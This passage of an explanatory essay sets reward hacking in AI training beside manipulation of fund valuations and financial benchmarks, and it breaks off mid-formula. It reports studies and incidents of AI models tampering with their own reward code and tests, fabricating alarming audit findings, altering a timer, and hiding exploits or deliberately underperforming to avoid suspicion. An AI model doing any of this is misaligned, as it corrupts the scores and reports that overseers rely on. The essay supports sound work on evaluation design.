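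Developers often use another model as the judge, and a policy can learn to satisfy that judge too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked. Then they planted behaviours in the models under investigation and gave a pass-or-fail reward. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned either to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

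Rosu and Wang were trying to build a useful auditor, not to catch a model cheating, so their result is better evidence about ordinary training than an experiment with a planted loophole. The case also resembles the quarter-end problem, because an auditor rewarded for alarming findings has a reason to produce them whether or not the model it examines has done anything wrong.

### Tests and code within the model's reach

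A model can't flatter a program that runs tests, but it may be able to read or edit the program. Denison and colleagues studied this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by giving a model increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward. The model first earned rewards for agreeing with users' political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they put it in a setting it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

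The model tampered with its own grading in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The rate was low, but training had never rewarded this kind of tampering, so the effects of training on milder cheating had carried over to a new kind.

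*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a more recent paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained models on four games with planted flaws, including ones that let the models tamper with their rewards or evaluate themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Models also find such flaws when nobody has planted them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described cheating during its ordinary capability tests. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster and instead altered the timer that measured its speed. METR thought o3 probably cheated more often on the research tasks because it could see their scoring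 code. If so, a model's cheating rate depends heavily on how much of the grader it can see, and the rate means little without a description of the test.

The behaviour has continued in newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid exploits that exposed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

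Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes an episode in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Fund managers who fear detection have a similar reason to prefer small overstatements of value to large ones. A designer who checks only for implausibly high results would miss both kinds of manipulation.

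These results come from hard tasks with automatic scoring, where a model can score well by cheating when honest work fails. They don't measure how often a model cheats on everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### Agents that rewrite their own test programs

A language model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, runs its code and records its results. Some agents are now allowed to edit much of their harness. A self-improving agent proposes a change to its harness, tries the new version on some tasks, and keeps it if the results look better. If the agent can also edit the part that measures or records those results, it can make them look better without getting better at the tasks.

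Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate harness tampering with a long list of edits that are harmless except for two lines, which overwrite the agent's accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. To test whether language models could spot such edits, they inserted pairs of edits, one tampering and one harmless, into real records of harness changes. Both edits in a pair sat in the same place and appeared to do the same job. GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheap model, located about 75 percent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the harmless edits. They then used Luna to audit published runs from four self-improving systems and one automated research system.

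Luna found tampering in every system, and the share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18 percent to 85 percent across systems. In one system, most of the problems were in the code that evaluates results, while another had an unusually large share in the code that records results.

These percentages probably overstate how often agents cheat in a way that looks deliberate. A harness change can contain many edits, and Luna could wrongly flag any of them. If a clean change contained ten edits and Luna had an independent 6.3 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would flag almost half of such changes. Real harmless edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble tampering. But their definition also doesn't require that an edit helped the agent's score, so careless record-keeping can count.

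How long the edits lasted may matter more than how many there were. In the two systems with the longest runs, some problems from the first ten iterations were still in the final best agent 80 to 100 iterations later. Those final agents had an average of 3.5 problems in one system and 5.2 in the other. The boost from pushing up a share price usually fades, but a change to scoring code can affect every later comparison until someone removes it.

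### A button that satisfied every need

An agent can distort a reward without access to its scoring code. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, studied small agents that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned a bonus for satisfying four artificial needs: seeing something new, picking up an object, putting one down, and opening or closing a door.

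Each need, h, starts an episode at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bonus at each step is the fall in

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where the w's are weights. Picking up the key, for example, reduces one of the h's, so V falls and the agent earns a bonus. Metoyer chose the weights and the other settings by an automated search for whatever helped agents learn two training tasks. It worked well. On the door task, agents with the bonus had an average success rate of 0.837 over the whole of training, compared with 0.286 for agents rewarded only for finishing.

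Metoyer then changed an action that had done nothing so that it set all four needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode immediately gave the agent the whole of V, about 0.64. Twenty new agents trained with this reset action and twenty without it. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, which is worse than with no bonus.

The agents gained very little in exchange, averaging a bonus of 0.637 per episode with the reset action and 0.592 without it. They could have used the action once, then fetched the key and collected the finishing reward as well. A designer who worked out only the best possible strategy might therefore have judged the reset action almost harmless.

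More likely, the reset action removed the bonuses that guided the agents. With the weights the search had chosen, three of the four needs never grow back within an episode. Once an agent has reset them, picking up the key or opening the door earns no further bonus, so the agent has to learn the whole sequence from only the reward for finishing. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, but it fits how the agents behaved. Late in training they used the reset action on about 8 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected from choosing among seven actions at random. Most of them hadn't learned the task, and they weren't resetting compulsively, the way rats pressed a lever in the original wireheading experiments.

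The automated search couldn't have avoided this failure, because the reset action had no effect during the search. The agents were small and had a simple artificial reward, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about language models. But the calculations for the example fund assume an agent that finds the best strategy, and a learning system can do much worse than that, both for its owner and on its own score.

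### Do models come to seek the grade itself?

Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether models are reward seekers, which adjust their behaviour to whatever they think the grader rewards, or have just picked up habits that score well. It's hard to tell by watching a model in normal conditions, because a grader usually rewards what users want, so a model that serves users and one that serves the grader behave the same way.

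The researchers solved this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

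The experiment requires a conflict between what the grader wants and what the users want. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that the others shared it. The researchers also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the user wanted.

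Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning run that made o3 more capable, none of which had safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots followed the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The snapshots differed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead. If the later snapshots had just absorbed the documents better, their response to every party should have strengthened, including users and leadership. The trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main tests, and the researchers don't know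 why.

Code style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. This is how often each snapshot broke its promise:

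| o3 snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the late snapshot saw any of the documents, it was already breaking its promise at close to that 87 percent rate. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, but learning that it rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest. That honesty seems to depend on the grader and might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was checking. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a report to regulators, showed the same widening gap.

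Learning to cheat on tests may also encourage this tendency. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of two other models that had learned through training to cheat on programming tests. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. There was no way to cheat on the style question, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, the training had changed more than how the model behaved on tests.

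All these results come from artificial tests on altered models, and the o3 snapshots weren't the version OpenAI released. When vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, reinforcement learning didn't have the same effect, so training on checkable answers doesn't always produce it.

Evidence from ordinary training is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion for some models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was attending to a grader, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was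 helping it score.

Attention to a grader isn't always a bad sign, since a student who thinks about the examiner may also learn the subject. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is more pessimistic about the general trend. It discusses models that write code to fit particular test cases or play down problems in their work, and describes them as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like systems that aim to do well in training and evaluation.

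### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research to develop a framework for measuring how training spreads traits. One prediction from the framework is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a model trains for 100,000 episodes, split evenly across its tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 10,000 episodes of practice if there are ten tasks, but only 100 if there are a thousand. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn a reward in every episode, however many tasks there are.

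But careful reading, arithmetic and honest checking are also useful across many tasks, so more varied tasks should strengthen them too. Variety therefore favours reward-seeking over these skills only if attention to the grader earns something extra. A capable model may gain little by thinking about a grader that rewards exactly what the designer wants, but where graders often have flaws, thinking about them gives the model an advantage it can't get from honest work.

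The o3 results don't show whether the variety of training tasks matters, because the four snapshots came from a single run and the later ones had trained for longer. A direct test would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on a few tasks and the other on many, and compare how strongly each then followed the grader.

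## How to choose a price or valuation that is harder to move

The manager of the example fund can raise the score in one afternoon because the fund values all its shares at a single price from a single moment. A designer can change this valuation method without changing how the fund pays the manager. The score could use an average of several prices, give some data more weight than others, leave out the effect of the manager's own orders, or rely on somebody else's valuation. Each works under some conditions and adds noise, delay or expense.

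### Averaging prices from several moments

Suppose the fund values its shares at the average of the closing prices on N different days. In the example, the effect of a purchase disappears by the next day, so the manager has to push up each close separately. If L is the price rise per share bought, buying q shares in equal parts over the N days raises each close, and therefore the average, by Lq/N. Every gain and loss in the manager's calculation is also divided by N. If the manager gives next quarter's score a weight of 0.9, the best order is therefore still 125,000 shares, but that order raises the mark by only 12.5/N cents, or about 0.4 cents with 30 closes.

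Trading fees then start to matter. With a single close, the first extra share is worth 10 cents to the manager, so a fee of a cent or two changes little. With 30 closes, it is worth a third of a cent, so any fee above that removes the incentive altogether.

Averaging doesn't help when the push lasts through all the readings. If the fund averaged 30 prices from the last half-hour of one day, the manager could buy 125,000 shares just before the first reading and raise all 30 by 12.5 cents. Real price impact fades gradually. In the Tokyo data, the effect of a small order shrank with the inverse square root of time. On that pattern, an order placed one minute before the first of 30 one-minute readings would raise their average by about 32 percent of the amount it raised the first reading. Averaging would therefore divide the push by about three, far less than the factor of 30 it would achieve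 if the effect vanished before the second reading.

Spacing readings further apart gives better protection but makes the mark more out of date. If a share's price typically moves 2 percent a day, the average of its last 30 closes typically differs from the latest close by about 6 percent. The average of 30 readings taken one minute apart typically differs from the latest reading by only about 0.3 percent. Investors who join or leave the fund need a current price, so a designer could keep the latest close for them and use the slower average only to score the manager.

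A closing auction collects buy and sell orders and fills them all at one price, so one tiny last-second order is unlikely to set the mark. The single price also cuts the manager's best order to 55,556 shares, as in the earlier calculation, which reduces the push on the price to 5.6 cents. But an auction still produces only one price a day.

For an AI agent, averaging could mean grading the same work several times over a period. A customer who gave a support agent five stars after some flattery may give it three a week later. But if the agent changes the scoring code, the effect doesn't wear off, so the average would still include it.

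### What happened when the currency fix was widened

In February 2015, after the currency-fix scandal, WM/Reuters lengthened the window for its 4 pm benchmark from one minute to five. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) gives the usual argument for a wider window, which is that manipulated trades have less influence when there are more trades. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in *Fixing the Fix?* (2018), using records that identified the firm behind each order.

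The fix samples one trade a second, then takes the midpoint between the median price of trades made at sellers' asking prices and the median price of those made at buyers' bids. To test a simplified version, the researchers simulated price paths, added large random distortions to five of the readings, and measured how far the median moved. It moved about half as far with a five-minute window as with a one-minute window, but even with the one-minute window it moved less than one basis point, because five distorted readings out of 60 barely affect a median.

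The simulation assumes that a manipulated trade distorts only its own reading, which is why averaging works so well at the example fund. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that real trades also affect later prices, so the test provides little evidence about a trader who pushes the rate early and lets the effect last.

The wider window made the benchmark harder for honest traders to match. A fund that has to trade at the fix tries to get the same price by trading during the window. The typical gap between traders' average price in the window and the fix rose from 1.22 to 7.07 basis points. For asset managers, it rose only from 1.35 to 2.08. The researchers had predicted from simulations that the longer window would only about double the gap, and they attribute part of the additional increase to a wider spread between buying and selling prices.

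The market also became easier to move in one respect, which works against the purpose of the reform. In the three months after the change, individual trades in the pound and the Australian dollar against the US dollar moved prices about 25 percent further than before, relative to trades earlier in the day.

The most encouraging evidence is that, from 2015, exchange rates generally stopped reversing after the fix. In most quarters from 2012 to 2014, rates that moved between the 15 minutes before the fix and the fix itself tended to move back in the 15 minutes after it. But these reversals had already been weakening, the press had exposed the collusion in 2013, and regulators had fined five banks three months before the window was widened. Evans and colleagues therefore don't claim that the wider window stopped the reversals.

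An even longer window might not help much. Benenchia, Galati and Lepone (2025), in *To fix or not to fix, the Fix*, simulated windows of 10 and 20 minutes for six currency pairs, using data from 2015 to 2023 from the benchmark's administrator. They found limited gains in robustness and concluded that a five-minute window still works broadly well. They measured robustness by how far the fix moves without its outlier checks. A larger move should mean a weaker benchmark, but they interpreted it as a stronger one. Correcting this would reverse which currencies seem to benefit from a longer window, though the results would still be mixed.

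A window also can't correct a price that was distorted before the window opened. The Full FX's *The Last Look…*, a trade column, describes an afternoon when the pound rose from about $1.3240 to $1.3275 in the 17 minutes before the window. It was flat to slightly lower by the end of the window and back in the $1.3240s about 15 minutes later. The median price in the window would have included nearly all of that rise. Manipulation needn't have been the cause, because honest banks also have a reason to trade early. *Hedge before the fix to avoid predatory traders*, an article on Risk.net, reports simulations in which slow, steady trading ahead of the fix cut the cost of filling clients' orders by up to 25 percent.

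### Giving small trades little weight

A simple average counts a trade of one share as much as a trade of 100,000, although the small trade is much cheaper to distort. Oil traders have reportedly exploited this by offering a small amount at a loss to push down a published price, then buying shiploads at the lower price. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) cite this case and work out how much weight each trade should get.

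In their model, each of n traders makes one trade, and an administrator estimates the asset's true value by adding up the prices, each multiplied by a weight f(s) that depends on the size of the trade, s. Some traders hold contracts that gain R dollars for every dollar the benchmark rises. Such a trader can distort the price of their own trade by z dollars. This adds R × f(s) × z to the value of their contracts and costs them γ × s × z, where γ sets how expensive it is to trade at a distorted price. They will manipulate if they can find a size at which

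R × f(s) > γ × s

If a benchmark price gave every trade the same weight, anyone with contracts tied to it could profit from moving it by making a small enough trade. Duffie and Dworczak prove that the best weight rises in proportion to the trade's size at first and then levels off, so that the largest trades all count about equally. This stops traders with very large contracts from gaining ever more influence by making ever larger trades.

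Here are their results for an example with ten traders:

| How the weight depends on size | Chance that a trader manipulates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best curve | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional up to a cap, then constant | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional throughout | 7% | 0.19 |

The most accurate benchmark attracts four times as much manipulation as the proportional one. Making weights proportional throughout discourages manipulators, but it also gives honest small trades very little influence, and in this example that loses more information than the manipulation does. A designer who only wants an accurate score should therefore tolerate some manipulation. If the manipulation is itself harmful, for instance because it is illegal, the proportional rule may be worth the extra error.

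Traders can get around the more accurate rules by splitting a large trade into several small ones, which together get more weight. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect this, the best rule is the volume-weighted average price, in which every share traded counts equally. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies the only weighting that withstands a certain form of collusion.

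Mitra (2019), in *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective*, derives similar weights from a different argument. A manipulator with limited money spends it when the benchmark's weight is largest relative to other people's trading. If the weights are proportional to trading volume, no moment is a better target than any other. But honest traders don't know in advance how much others will trade, so they can't match such a benchmark exactly.

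No weighting can make up for too little trading. In Duffie and Dworczak's model, the administrator can prevent all manipulation only if the largest R is no more than n × γ × the average size of a trade. LIBOR was far from meeting a condition like this, because banks' actual borrowing was tiny compared with the contracts that depended on the rate.

### Mean or median

Duffie and Dworczak consider only weighted averages. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, asks when a median would be harder to move. The answer depends on the manipulator's costs. A fixed cost applies to any tampering with a reading, however small, while a variable cost rises ever faster the further the manipulator moves the reading.

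If tampering has only variable costs, the cheapest way to raise the mean by $1 is to raise every reading by $1. That also raises the median by $1, so the median can't be more expensive to move. If there are only fixed costs, the mean is a poor choice, because a manipulator can pay once and raise a single reading as far as they like. To raise the median, they have to get half of the readings to or above their target. When both kinds of cost matter, Hernando-Veciana finds that the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging. It should drop more readings when fixed costs matter more.

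Some cryptocurrency lending programs use an automatic price benchmark to decide how much a customer may borrow. Hernando-Veciana describes how a trader spent $10 million to inflate the price of a token on one such platform, Mango Markets. The trader then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against the token and defaulted.

The same reasoning applies when several AI graders score an agent's work. Suppose five graders would each honestly give an answer 5 out of 10, and the agent finds a phrase that makes one of them give 10. The mean rises to 6, but the median stays at 5 until the agent has fooled three graders. The median is the better choice in this case because the effort of finding the phrase doesn't depend on how far it moves a grader's score. If the agent has to work harder for each extra point, the mean is better, because raising it by one point takes an extra point from all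 five graders, while raising the median by one point takes an extra point from only three.

This assumes that the agent has to fool each grader separately. If the graders are five copies of the same model, one phrase may fool them all, and the designer then gets little more protection than from a single grader. Graders built on different models, or given different information about the task, are less likely to fail together.

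### Relying less on data that agents can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a reward should depend on a measurement when some agents are better at gaming it than others. They model the measurement as

x = η + mβγ

Here η is what the measurement x would be without gaming, γ is the agent's ability to game it (a different quantity from Duffie and Dworczak's γ), and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. The designer chooses β, the reward's weight on x. Agents game x more when β is larger.

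The designer wants the reward to match η. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, once the designer has corrected for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to the data, and the second is the cost of gaming.

A naive designer studies data from before the reward existed, finds that x predicts η perfectly, and sets β to 1. Agents start gaming, and the error is 1, no better than if the designer had ignored the data. The designer could then re-estimate the relationship from the new data and adjust the weight, repeating this each time agents respond. This process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, where re-estimating gives the same weight again and the error is 0.32.

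Frankel and Kartik prove that an even lower weight is better. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. At 0.68 the designer is making the best use of the data, so a slightly lower weight loses very little information. It also discourages gaming, which makes the data more accurate, and that gain is larger than the loss.

The lower weight is hard to stick to. At 0.59, the data are clean enough that a new analysis would give a weight of 0.74. If the designer adopts it, agents will game more and the data will get worse again. The designer therefore has to commit to 0.59, even though doing so appears to ignore good evidence.

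Repeatedly retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs is similar to the repeated re-estimation. Frankel and Kartik's result suggests giving an easily influenced signal, such as users' thumbs-up ratings, less weight than the latest data seem to justify. The advice can reverse if the designer also values the ability that agents use to game the signal. For example, a student who is good at preparing for a test may also do well in later courses, so a college may want its admissions to reflect that skill.

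### Subtracting the agent's own price impact

If every agent gamed a measure by the same known amount, the designer could subtract that amount and lose no information. A fund could try this by estimating how far its manager's orders moved the closing price and removing that effect from its valuation. If the estimate were perfect, the manager would gain nothing from pushing up the price but would still overpay for the new shares, and so would have no reason to buy them.

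Now suppose the estimate is 20 percent too low, so a fifth of the push stays in the mark. If the agent's score covers only the current quarter, buying q shares gradually changes it by

0.2Lq × (Q + q) − 0.5Lq² = L(0.2Qq − 0.3q²)

where Q is the number of shares the fund already holds. The first term on the left is the remaining markup on all its shares, and the second is what the agent overpaid. The score is highest when q = Q/3. At the example fund, the agent would buy 333,333 shares and push the price up by 33 cents. Its score would rise by about $33,000, while the fund would lose about $56,000. Without any correction this agent would buy without limit, so the subtraction helps a great deal, but a modest error still leaves a strong incentive.

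An estimate that is too high causes the opposite problem. When the agent sells, the designer adds back more than the sale took off the price, so selling raises the mark. With an estimate 20 percent too high, the agent's best move is to sell a seventh of its holding. A cautious designer could use a high estimate for purchases and a low one for sales. The agent could then no longer gain by buying or selling just to raise the mark, but honest trading would look less profitable than it is.

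Estimating an order's effect on the price to within 20 percent is difficult. Vasaikar's estimate of the square-root law's multiplier for Apple halved after a correction for bias. Even a correct average can be far off on a particular day, because the effect of a single large order is almost impossible to distinguish from other price movements.

Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, suggest valuing a holding at what the fund could expect to get by selling all of it. Under the square-root law, this is

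market price × Q × (1 − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V))

where Y is the law's multiplier, and σ and V are again the share's daily volatility and trading volume. The average discount is two-thirds of the price fall on the final share. For a trade of a fifth of a day's volume, which moved the price by about 0.9 percent in the earlier example, the discount is 0.6 percent.

This method doesn't require knowing which trades the manager made. With the example fund's linear impact, selling a million shares would push the price from $20 to $19, so the holding is worth $19.5 million. If the manager first buys 125,000 shares, the market price rises, but the fund has more shares to sell. After subtracting the cost of the extra shares, the holding is still worth exactly $19.5 million.

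Under square-root impact, the two effects no longer cancel. If buying 100,000 shares still raises the price by 10 cents, the purchase adds about $103,000 to the fund's ordinary valuation after costs and about $71,000 to its impact-adjusted valuation. Caccioli and colleagues designed their method mainly to warn about positions that are too large to sell safely, especially those bought with borrowed money. The method discounts large holdings but starts from the current market price, which the manager may have pushed up.

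They recommend estimating volatility and volume over a long period, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week. Otherwise a sudden shock could lower valuations, prompt funds to sell, and push prices down further. Leaving out that week also prevents a manager from reducing the discount with a burst of trading just before the valuation.

Both kinds of correction miss some cases. If a manager delays a sale until after the quarter ends, there is no order to subtract. If a sister fund buys instead, the star fund's records show no purchase and its holding is no larger.

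Designers of AI graders can face the same problem. If a grader favours long answers, the designer can estimate the bonus for length and subtract it from the score. Padding an answer still raises its score if the estimate is too low, and leaving out useful material raises it if the estimate is too high.

### Getting an independent valuation

Averages and corrections for price impact require market prices. For a private loan, the designer can instead assign the estimate to an outside valuer rather than the manager. How much this helps depends on who chooses and pays the valuer, who supplies the information, and how easily others can influence the result.

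A manager can bias the mark by choosing among the estimates of honest valuers. Suppose each valuer's estimate is typically off by 4 points, as in the earlier loan example, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. If the manager uses the highest estimate, the mark will be too high by about 3.4 points on average with three valuers and about 4.7 points with five.

If the fund commits in advance to averaging all three estimates, the bias disappears and the typical error falls to 2.3 points, but the fund pays three fees instead of one. The fund's board could instead appoint a single valuer for a fixed term, which is cheaper. The manager then can't replace the valuer for giving a low figure, and the valuer doesn't depend on the manager for the next contract. Investors pay the fees indirectly in either case.

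Even a carefully chosen valuer can give false values if the manager controls the information it uses. Infinity Q's outside pricing service did so because the firm's founder could change the service's inputs and code. It is safer for borrowers to send their accounts and payment records directly to the valuer or the fund's administrator. The fund may wait longer for its valuations because the valuer needs time to check the records.

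An outsider can also give in to pressure. ISDAFIX, a benchmark for interest-rate swaps, relied on quotes from a panel of dealers. Duffie and Dworczak describe a US regulator's finding that traders at Deutsche Bank told a swaps broker what benchmark level they needed. At least once, the broker said it needed to know how much "ammo" they had to move the level on the screen, apparently meaning how much they were prepared to lose on trades. Several dealers paid more than $600 million in fines for manipulating the benchmark.

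In March 2015, a new version of the benchmark replaced the panel with market data, a change that the Financial Conduct Authority examined in *Benchmark regulation and market quality*. Evans and colleagues report that research on the reform found the swap market became easier to trade in, probably because the new benchmark was more transparent. Market data can replace a panel only for assets that people trade often enough, which rules out most private loans.

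For an AI agent that writes code, the closest equivalent to an independent valuer is a set of tests that the agent can't read or edit. Developers can run the tests on a separate machine and send back only the result. This blocks the simplest kinds of tampering, but an agent that can submit any number of times may still work out from the results what the tests check.

Tests can also miss much of what the designer wants. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed tests written by the projects' maintainers on 38 percent of a set of programming tasks. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand and found that none were ready to use as written. It estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one. Newer models write much better code, but a test suite still measures only what its writers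 thought to check. Human reviewers can notice what the tests miss, but they cost more, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to mislead them.

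## How to set the reward so that moving the score does not pay

If every available price or valuation is too easy for the agent to move, a designer can still change how much the agent gains from moving it. Employers do this by adjusting how bonuses depend on the score and when they are paid. AI researchers have gone further by changing which consequences a learning algorithm credits to the agent.

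### Bonuses that fall as fast as they rise

Fund managers have a reason to pump when a point of return is worth more to them this quarter than next, as it is for funds near the top of the rankings. A straight-line bonus removes this reason because it adds a fixed amount for every dollar of gain and subtracts the same amount for every dollar of loss, in every quarter. A patient manager at the example fund then weights next quarter's score fully (d = 1) and buys nothing.

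But most bonuses can't go below zero. Suppose the manager receives 20 percent of each quarter's gain and pays nothing back after a loss. The fund is already certain to end this quarter with a gain, and it has a 60 percent chance of a gain next quarter. A dollar lost next quarter reduces the bonus only if the fund still has a gain that quarter, so d is about 0.6. At that weight, the manager buys two million shares. Buying that many also makes a loss next quarter more likely, which lowers d further.

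Many hedge funds use a high-water mark, which narrows this gap. After a price that the manager pushed up falls back, the manager earns no incentive fee until the fund regains its earlier peak, so the fee from the inflated price is only an advance on later fees. But after poor performance, investors tend to leave and managers tend to close the fund, and the manager then keeps the advance. *The Hedge Fund Game*, a working paper, shows that unskilled managers can game any fee that carries no penalty for poor results, earning at least as much per dollar of expected return as the most skilled managers.

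A person can't pay back more than they own, and will probably want a higher salary for taking the risk. An AI agent has no such limit, because a negative reward is only a number. But its designer can accidentally bring the problem back by replacing all negative rewards with zero or ending the episode after a large loss. The agent then keeps the reward for the rise and avoids part of the penalty for the fall.

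Measuring over a longer period gives the manager fewer dates to aim at, but can give them more reason to move the score on each one. Suppose a manager values a dollar paid in a year at 90 cents. With quarterly bonuses, the discount factor d is about 0.974 and the manager's best order is 27,400 shares, which costs the fund about $1,500 over four quarters. With one annual bonus, d is 0.9, the best order is 125,000 shares, and the fund loses about $7,800. If the bonus cannot fall below zero, the annual bonus can instead lead to the smaller loss, because a fund is usually more likely to gain over a year than over a quarter, so the manager is more likely to pay for the reversal.

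### Paying later

Deferral means paying a bonus some time after the work. If the designer delays the payment but still calculates the bonus from the 31 March closing price, the manager still buys on 31 March to raise it. Every quarter's bonus is delayed equally, so the manager cares as much as before about this quarter's score relative to next quarter's.

Calculating the bonus from a later price instead, say the close on 30 September, would only delay the manager's purchase. Buying on 31 March would no longer raise the bonus, because the effect on the price is gone by 1 April, but buying the same 125,000 shares on 30 September would raise that day's close by 12.5 cents.

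Chief executives seem to do something similar with company news. They often receive shares that they can't sell until a vesting date. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months*, found that chief executives released 20 percent more discretionary news in months when they were due to sell such shares. Only positive news increased, and they released less news in the months just before and after. The vesting dates had been set years earlier, so the company's current situation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

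The effect on prices was small and partly temporary. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *For CEOs Equity and Press Releases Timing Is Everything*, one release raised the share price by 28 basis points over 16 days, but only 14 basis points remained after 31 days. On the average vesting of $5.18 million, 28 basis points is worth about $14,500. An executive can gain just by choosing when to announce true news.

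Deferring the reward works better against generous estimates. If the reward for a private loan waits until the borrower repays or defaults, it depends on the cash received rather than the manager's opinion of the loan's value. But the wait can last years, and a learning system learns slowly when its rewards arrive that late.

A clawback lets the employer take back a bonus that later turns out to be undeserved. If the example fund takes back the bonus on any gain that disappears within a day, the manager earns nothing from a single push. To keep the bonus, the manager would have to hold the price up on the second day too, which roughly doubles the cost. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses after an accounting restatement, but that trigger would miss a pushed closing price, because a fund that copied the price correctly has no accounting error to restate.

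*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* shows that deferral and clawbacks can't end gaming unless investors can also see a manager's positions and strategy. Suppose a manager with no skill sells a kind of insurance that earns the fund about 11 percent in a good year but wipes it out in one year out of ten, so on average the fund gains nothing. Until the loss, the returns look like those of an excellent investor. The chance of five good years in a row is 59 percent, so a bonus deferred for five years would probably still be paid. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, go further and argue that performance bonuses are a poor way to align interests in finance.

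### Drawing the date at random

Now suppose the designer picks the reading date at random from 20 trading days and reveals it only afterwards. A purchase on any one day has a 1 in 20 chance of counting, but the manager overpays for the shares either way. At d = 0.9, the first share bought on a given day is worth half a cent to the manager, compared with 10 cents when the date is known. Without fees, the manager would buy about 5,000 shares on each of the 20 days and raise each close by half a cent, but a fee of one cent a share would stop the buying.

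Averaging 20 closes reduces the effect of a one-day push about as much as picking one of those days at random, and gives a steadier measure. A random date gives a price that the market actually reached, but it protects the score only while the date stays secret and each push fades quickly. For example, if the manager marks a loan at 98 on all 20 days, its value is 98 whichever day the designer picks.

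### Judging plans by today's rule

Suppose an AI agent can alter its own reward function. An ordinary agent adds up

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the rule in force at that time. If the agent can replace Θ₂ with a more generous rule, every later reward goes up.

Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent that is choosing what to do at time 1 adds up

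R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

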